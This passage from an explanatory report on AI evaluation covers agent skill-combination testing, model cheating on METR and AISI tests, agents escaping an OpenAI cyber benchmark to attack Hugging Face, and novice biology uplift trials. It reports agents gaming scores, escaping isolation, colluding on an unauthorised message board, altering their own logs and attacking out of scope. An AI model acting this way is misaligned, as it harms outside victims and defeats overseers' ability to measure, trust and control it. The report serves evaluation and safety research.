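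The theorem assumes that the rules are known, that a capability is never used up, and that an outcome counts as reached whenever its prerequisites are present. Under these assumptions, removing a capability can never make a safe system unsafe. Real systems don't always work this way. For example, if a nurse must approve messages before they are sent, removing the approval step makes the system more dangerous.

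The theorem also doesn't show how often dangerous combinations occur or whether an agent would use them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known that permissions can combine in this way, and doesn't claim to have found an accident in a deployed system. Of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step with joint prerequisites. Most such steps could be harmless, like booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules. An automatic rule identified many of these steps, and a replication on two other benchmarks was still pending.

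The theorem also allows some guarantees based on single checks. A hub could prevent this kind of disclosure by rejecting every skill that can send data out. But in Wang and colleagues' study, 70.5% of the ClawHub skills can do that, so the hub would lose most of its catalogue.

### Too many combinations to test

The main practical objection to testing combinations is that there are too many. Besides their 45 pairs, ten on-off factors form 120 triples, and there are 1,013 combinations of two or more in all:

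2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013.

The 651 skills that passed inspection form about 45.8 million triples.

The objection is weaker for checks that don't run the agent. A program can pool the capabilities of everything a user has installed and compare them with a list of forbidden patterns. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in less than a millisecond when a user adds a skill. It also catches patterns that need three skills, without listing any triples. The clinic has only one installed set to check at a time, rather than the millions of possible combinations a hub faces.

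Running the agent is slower, because each combination needs a task, a safe environment and repeated trials. Fractional factorial designs reduce this work by testing only a selected fraction of the combinations. The table shows invented harm rates for four of the eight combinations of three skills, A, B and C. In this example, harm occurs only when A and B are both present, and C has no effect.

| Test | A | B | C | Harm rate |
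|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | on | 0% |
| 2 | on | off | off | 0% |
| 3 | off | on | off | 0% |
| 4 | on | on | on | 12% |

The average harm rate is 6% with C on and 0% with C off, so C seems to add 6 percentage points. But in these four tests, C is on exactly when A and B have the same setting, so C's effect can't be separated from the interaction between A and B, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Running more tests reduces it. A standard design for ten factors tests 128 of the 1,024 possible combinations of settings and can separate all 45 pairwise interactions from one another and from the single effects, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. If a harm needs three skills, evaluators using this design may attribute it to the wrong pair.

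### Covering every pair in six tests

Software testers often need only to find a failure, not to estimate each factor's effect. They use covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of settings for any two factors (or three, or more) at least once. The four tests above cover all pairs of settings for A, B and C.

Six tests are enough to cover all four on-off combinations of every pair among ten skills. In the first test, all the skills are off. Each skill is on in a different set of three of the other five tests, which is possible because there are ten such sets. Any two of these sets share at least one test, in which both skills are on. Because the sets differ, there is also a test in which only the first skill is on and another in which only the second is. Twelve tests can cover all eight on-off combinations of every triple. The method also works for factors with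 more than two settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which nine tests cover the allowed pairs for four factors, two with three settings each and two with two.

Covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) gives some support for this in conventional software, where arrays that cover every combination of four to six factors come close to exhaustive testing in some cases. Agents are harder to test because they don't behave the same way every time. If a pair causes harm in 5% of runs, a tester needs 59 runs of a combination that includes it for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Six tests would then require 354 runs.

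Other skills can also hide a failure by making the agent more cautious. This might happen in any of the last five tests, since each has six skills on at once. The control with a harmful request suggests this is possible, because the models complied less often with skills installed than without. When a test does fail, the tester needs more runs to find the cause, because six skills form 15 pairs.

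An array covers only the factors the tester includes. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on testing models that answer questions about images, points out that how testers divide inputs into factors determines what the coverage guarantees. If the clinic's tester varies which skills are on but always gives the assistant the same request, the array won't reveal a pair of skills that fails only when a patient's message contains misleading instructions.

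### Choosing combinations by threat

The third way to reduce the work is to start from possible harms. A threat model describes what an attacker might want, what the attacker can control and how harm could follow. The clinic might decide that its worst outcomes are disclosing a record and sending dangerous advice, then test only the skills that could contribute to either. This focuses testing on the most damaging failures and can cover a combination of four skills that a pairwise array might miss.

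Testing based on a threat model misses harms that nobody has thought of. The ten patterns in Wang and colleagues' checker consist of technical capabilities such as reading files and starting programs. None covers a skill that vouches for another skill, so the checker cannot directly detect trust transfer, which had the highest average harm rate in Xie and colleagues' tests. A sensible plan would use a threat model to choose which combinations get hundreds of runs, and a covering array to look for unexpected harms among the rest.

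Some combinations may be easier to prevent than to test. Wang and colleagues suggest isolating skills from one another, or asking the user before data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one that uses the network. The clinic could let the reminder skill see only names and appointment times. It would then need to test whether that restriction holds, which is much less work than testing every skill that might later be installed alongside the reminder skill.

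## Cheating in tests: how a model's behaviour changes its capability scores and its risk

An agent that can run commands can interfere with the test it is taking. If it passes without doing the task, its score reflects its tendency to cheat as well as its skill. In June 2026, such cheating spoiled a widely followed capability measurement of a leading model. Two weeks later, agents trying to cheat on a different test broke into a real company's systems.

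### The 50% time horizon

METR, an independent research organisation, tests how much AI systems can do without human help. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

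As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on the tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve is the exam formula again, with time on a logarithmic scale:

P = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and a is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%. Suppose h is 8 hours and a is 0.6. A one-hour task is shorter than the horizon by three doublings, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8), or 86%. For a 64-hour task, it is 14%.

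*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

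### Three horizons for one model

METR (2026) used this suite to test GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

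The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Changing the scoring rule makes the largest about 24 times the smallest. At a doubling time of 131 days, horizons would take about 20 months to grow that much. The scoring rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

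Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

### Why the score is ambiguous

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. Without cheating, it solves 30 and fails 50, and it cheats on the other 20. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if it counts as success, and 30/80 = 37.5% if the tester discards the runs where it cheated. The tester wants to know how many of the 100 tasks the model could have solved honestly, and that could be any number from 30 to 50.

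The right answer depends on why the model cheated. If it cheats only when it is stuck, it would have failed most of those 20 tasks, and 30% is about right. If it cheats whenever cheating is quicker, it could perhaps have solved most of them, and the true figure is nearer 50%. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on the cheated tasks as on the others. The scores can't show which assumption is correct, because they don't record what the model would have done without the shortcut.

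METR's usual rule gives something like a lower limit on the model's capability. The rule is reasonable for a customer who wants working software, but less suitable for judging danger, because finding an answer that a system was built to conceal is also a skill, and it could be useful in an attack.

Testers can remove some of the ambiguity by closing the loophole and running the task again. They can also change the instructions, since METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat. Either change makes the task a slightly different test, so METR would have to rerun older models on it for a fair comparison. A capable model may also find another loophole.

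METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Its own measurement could not have supported the conclusion, because 11 hours and 270 hours might require quite different precautions.

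### How often models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cyber evaluations. In these tests a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking a simulated system within set limits. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

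| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. All the rates are minimum estimates, because the language model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some.

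AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and concluded that training has a large influence on cheating. The data covered five models from two developers, so a moderate trend could have gone undetected. But if cheating is largely independent of capability, testers can't correct a capability score by assuming that similarly capable models cheat equally often. They have to measure cheating for each model, on the same runs that produce the score.

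Detecting cheating takes a lot of work. When AISI asked models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works, often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people review the records behind all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. A company that uses a model for work that is hard to check would need similar precautions. If asked to compare each draft with medical guidelines, the clinic's assistant might record the check as done without doing it.

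### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, distorts results in a different way. A cheating model mainly makes its capability score unreliable, while an evaluation-aware model may also behave differently in the test from how it behaves in use. A simple formula shows the problem. If w is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, then

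measured rate of misconduct = w × m_test + (1 − w) × m_real,

where m_test is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test and m_real is how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. With invented values of 2% for m_test and 10% for m_real, a model that recognises 75% of tests has a measured rate of 4%. A successor that recognises 95% has a measured rate of 2.4%. It looks better behaved, but in real use both models misbehave 10% of the time.

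Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans and 0.5 for guessing. However, a model that can tell the difference when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted.

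Agents can also look for evidence about their test environment. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent in a closed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment.

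A model's ability to recognise tests makes good results harder to interpret. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what such tests can show. The number of flags alone can't show whether Astra is better aligned or recognised more of the simulations.

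METR found Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sensible, but it makes it hard for developers to prove that a model's behaviour has improved. They would need evidence from outside the test, such as monitoring of real use, or a way to check what the model recognised during the test.

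### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a flag as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, in what OpenAI's technical report describes as a secure environment for cyber evaluations. Instead, they escaped, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model about the size of Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

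OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both independent groups, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board that nobody had authorised, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

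Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, because the weakness they had to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway and soon found one, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

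As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. In that case, a capability score would have been wrong, but Hugging Face would have been unharmed. The agents' misunderstanding of the test made the outcome much worse.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results could help others cheat, so the pursuit of a high score doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. A test of whether a single agent cheats to improve its own score would miss this willingness to help others.

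At least 20% of the agents in the records also showed a clear interest in altering the log of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in altering parts of it. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scoring program, not people. The alterations could still have misled human investigators, and larger ones would have been harder to find.

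The investigation has limits. OpenAI agreed the list of questions with the researchers and could remove non-public information from the published text. The three researchers spent six days on the premises and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's report mentions unexpected communication between agents as early as May, which falls outside that period.

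### Four conditions for one attack

The attack seems to have required at least four things at once. The agents had enough cyber skill to break into a well-run company's systems. They tended to keep looking for a way to pass when they couldn't pass honestly. They gained access to the internet and to shared infrastructure, despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. There were also many agents, and they shared what they found.

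The first three matter because less skilled agents would have failed, agents inclined to report a broken task would have had no reason to attack, and agents without access could not have reached Hugging Face. As evidence for the fourth, Wijk and colleagues identified several achievements that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have managed even with a very long run. Some experiments needed one agent to end its run while others waited to see what happened.

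Numbers also make rare behaviour likely. If each agent acts independently and has probability p of doing something, the chance that at least one of n agents does it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one agent in 10,000 would set up a secret message board, a test of 100 separate agents has a 1% chance of revealing it. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is 86%. Once the board exists, the agents are no longer independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Presumably, a far smaller share of agents would have attacked on their own.

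Each of these conditions might have looked tolerable on its own, as can happen when a combination of skills is reviewed one skill at a time. A developer would learn from a high cyber score that its model could do damage, and might see a measured cheating rate of 10% mainly as a nuisance for whoever analyses the results. Reviewers might judge the test environment adequate for agents that stay on task. None of these three assessments covers a large group of skilled agents determined to pass an impossible test.

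A single incident can't show how large the interaction was. Four factors that are each present or absent make 16 combinations, and the July attack shows what happened in only one of them. Nobody has published a controlled repetition, for example with the same agents and only possible tasks. One would be valuable because AISI had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In one of its cyber tests, which was also impossible by mistake, a model went outside AISI's systems to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. AISI stopped it without damage. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they are a good reason to include some deliberately impossible tasks in safety tests and see what the agents do.

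### Measuring unrequested attacks

In September 2026 AISI published a test that measures several of these factors together. It recorded how often models in simulations carried out supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people will install, without authorisation. Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Neither a capability score nor a refusal score would show this. A capability test measures how often a model succeeds when testers tell it to attack, and a refusal test measures how often it declines a harmful request. A model that refuses every harmful request could still attack when nobody has asked it to. The rate in AISI's test is roughly a product:

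rate of completed attacks = probability of trying × probability of success when trying.

The product is closer to what a potential victim cares about, but it doesn't show which part changed. Suppose a developer's old model completes an attack in 5% of runs and its new model in 20%. The table gives two explanations that each fit these rates.

| | Old model tries | Old model succeeds when it tries | New model tries | New model succeeds when it tries |
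|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is more skilled but less inclined to attack | 50% | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| The new model is equally skilled but more inclined to attack | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

If the first explanation applied to Astra, OpenAI would be right that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol, even though Astra would complete more attacks. The two organisations also tested different situations. OpenAI's simulation used its own coding tasks, many of which probably offered little opportunity for an attack, while AISI built scenarios in which an attack was possible. In its summary, AISI refers to attack activity becoming more frequent, which is some evidence that Astra also attempts more attacks. Evaluators could resolve this by reporting attempts and successes separately.

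Astra may also have realised that the targets were simulated. This could have made it behave better, if it recognised a safety test, or attack more freely, if it took the scenario for a hacking exercise. Because the scenarios were built for a test, their attack rate can't be taken as the share of ordinary tasks that would end in an attack.

The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations, though in other models. AISI reviewed 122 cyber test runs after its own agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single Sol run and the other 17 from Claude Mythos 5. At least 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) therefore went out of scope, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs. The runs weren't designed to compare the models, which may have had different tasks.

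### Responses in October 2026

These incidents all happened during tests, so evaluation has become a source of risk. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its own test environments and the work still to do. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent for AI companies and how it plans to develop them with industry. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps in both the training and the evaluation of frontier models. On 23 October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in its tests.

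Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security. Their definition of a near miss would cover a failed attempt like the one AISI stopped. They advise organisations to expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls frequently, and to assess the risks before evaluation as well as before deployment.

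This definition combines what an agent tends to do with what it manages to do, and it applies outside cyber security, for instance to unauthorised payments. It excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent. This boundary may be hard to apply to groups of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents from the Hugging Face investigation, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. Each of the nine was in some sense following an instruction, but no person had given it. The definition's phrase "one or more" suggests that the agencies would judge the group as a whole.

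Outside testers can measure such behaviour only if developers give them the models, preferably before release and with some safeguards removed. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the UK's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all.

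## From biology test scores to work in a laboratory

A model can attack a computer network by itself, but it can't physically do laboratory work, so if it contributes to a biological weapon, it will probably do so through a person who follows its advice. Developers and governments still rely heavily on written tests to judge this risk. They reason that a model that answers biology questions as well as an expert would help a novice in the laboratory.

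That inference needs at least four further assumptions:

- The user asks the right questions. The clinic's patient with chest discomfort asked which antacid to buy, and a beginner in a laboratory may also miss the detail that matters.
- The user understands the answers well enough to act on them and to notice mistakes.
- The user has the necessary manual skill, or can learn it from instructions.
- The model does not refuse to help.

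Most benchmarks skip the first three, because experts write the questions and the answers go to a grader rather than to a beginner in a laboratory.

### Expert scores on paper

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models with people who had PhDs or similar experience. The experts scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

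Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives newer scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems in virus experiments. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. Since these virologists do laboratory work for a living, a high score evidently isn't necessary for that work, and it may not be sufficient either.

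Models also help novices write laboratory protocols. AISI found that non-experts who used them had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the model users would have.

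In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

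Yet the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices therefore missed out on some of the models' ability even in desk work, which needed no manual skill. Refusals were a smaller problem, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information despite the models' safeguards. The groups were small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice problems and 47 doing the programming ones.

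### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studies uplift in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

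For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day on tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mostly left out refusals and tested the other assumptions together.

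Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nearly everyone had expected a better result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a strong forecasting record. The table compares the result with their median forecasts and with the rates Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning the trial.

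| | Internet only | With models | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.15 |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | | | about −10 to +7 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

### What "no significant difference" means here

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it even if the models had no effect. This does not show that the models had no effect. So few people succeeded that two more finishing in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

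Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To detect a doubling of the success rate with the 90% reliability they had planned for, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group.

The trial all but rules out the forecast that 27% of people with models could complete the sequence, since the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would then be about one in a million. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points also lies well outside the interval for the difference. But the forecast ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval for the ratio, because the forecasters had overestimated both groups. So the trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent within eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they could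 double a small chance of success. Whether they could matters a lot for estimates of risk, because a weapons project is a chain of steps, for which ratios are usually a more natural measure than differences.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, a modest benefit, but the 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, so it remains plausible that models provide no benefit. Under the assumptions of the analysis, there is an 85.5% probability that models help and a 2.5% probability that they make success more than 2.62 times as likely.

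Other results point the same way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because using a model could have affected who dropped out.

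The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because someone who gets stuck early in a task misses all its later steps. One early advantage can therefore put the group ahead at many steps.

### Where the help got lost

Participants could get useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. AISI had found a similar weakness in work that didn't involve novices. Models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put the whole design together. Part of the problem was therefore a weakness in the models themselves,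 which their high benchmark scores had not revealed.

How participants used the models also contributed to the result. Models can examine photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the participants with access to a model never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

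It isn't clear whether heavier use would have solved this. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Neither comparison is randomised, since participants chose how much to use the models. They may have asked more because their experiments were going well or because they were stuck.

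The trial can't show how much each failed assumption affected the result. A third group, in which an expert typed the questions and a novice did the work, would show how much the novices' questions mattered.

### Uplift depends on the user and the task

For a given person and task,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

A benchmark score doesn't measure either of these probabilities. The same model, with the same score, might raise a novice's chance of success from 5% to 7% and a trained technician's from 40% to 60%, because the technician knows what to ask and can carry out the answer. Or it might barely help the technician, who may already know what it can tell them. Uplift therefore depends on the combination of the model, the user's skill and the task. A trial can measure it because real users supply the questions, judgement and manual work, and the control group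 shows what they could have done without the model.

A trial measures uplift only for the people and tasks it includes. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience changed the effect of models on the cell-growing task and found no clear evidence that it did. But everyone in the trial was nearly a beginner, so this result can't show how models would affect trained biologists. The effect varied more clearly by task, with a gain of 13.5 points for growing cells and none for the full core sequence.

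The task also can't be too easy or too hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. After two attempts at a standard procedure with bacteria, four of the five people using ChatGPT o1 had succeeded, as had three of the five using only the internet. The groups were far too small to show an effect, and the researchers had helped people who got stuck. They also judged the task too easy, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. The core sequence in the Boston trial was too hard, and so few people finished it that a difference was hard to detect.

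Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for detailed observation of how people use a model instead of statistical significance. In their early sessions, they observed that a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept giving volunteers instructions to press red buttons that their equipment didn't have. But observation alone can't show how many people would have succeeded without a model. Recording progress at each step within a randomised trial, as Hong and colleagues did, provides some evidence of both how people use a model and how many would succeed without one.

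### Slow trials and fast releases

The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers in a post for METR (2026), compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. The time it took was a bigger problem. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared six months after the last session. The researcher therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every new model.

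Keeping a control group away from AI is also becoming harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use chatbots at home. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

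Researchers also have to use safe substitutes, because nobody should ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. The Boston participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so their task was easier in these respects than a real project. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Because these differences have opposite effects on the chance of success, the trial's success rates can't be read as the chance that a real attempt would succeed.

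No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% for novices using models. Their forecast for the first trial was wrong, which is a reason to treat this one with caution, though the earlier error was an overestimate.

The closest newer evidence comes from an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which tested an unnamed model before its release with 527 non-experts. The participants only wrote plans, which specialists scored without knowing who had used the model. The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of biology cases, but the study found no material uplift in biology. Material uplift required a statistically significant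 improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide on safeguards before trials like these can finish. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

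The Boston trial bears mainly on CB-1. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out this kind of help. Participants in the trial had access to Opus 4, and few succeeded. But the trial can't rule out significant help either, because its interval extends to a ratio of 2.62, so the result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic has since treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities as well.

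The judgement on CB-2 is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true because CB-2 now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model could give a skilled team significant uplift by saving it months of work, without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

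The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, which is much closer to the definition of uplift. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Judging by these phrases, though, the change raised the threshold, and the same evidence might have met the old one.

Anthropic also concluded that, with Claude Mythos 5.1, a well-resourced team would still need the highly specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. In an outside review of the public evidence, MCNAIR notes that this judgement depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

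The Boston trial provides little evidence about CB-2, because trained biologists already know what to ask and how to do the work. The METR post calls for pilot trials with expert teams to begin now. Its author expects these trials to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit than novices and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

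## From cyber benchmark scores to expected damage: a quantitative risk model

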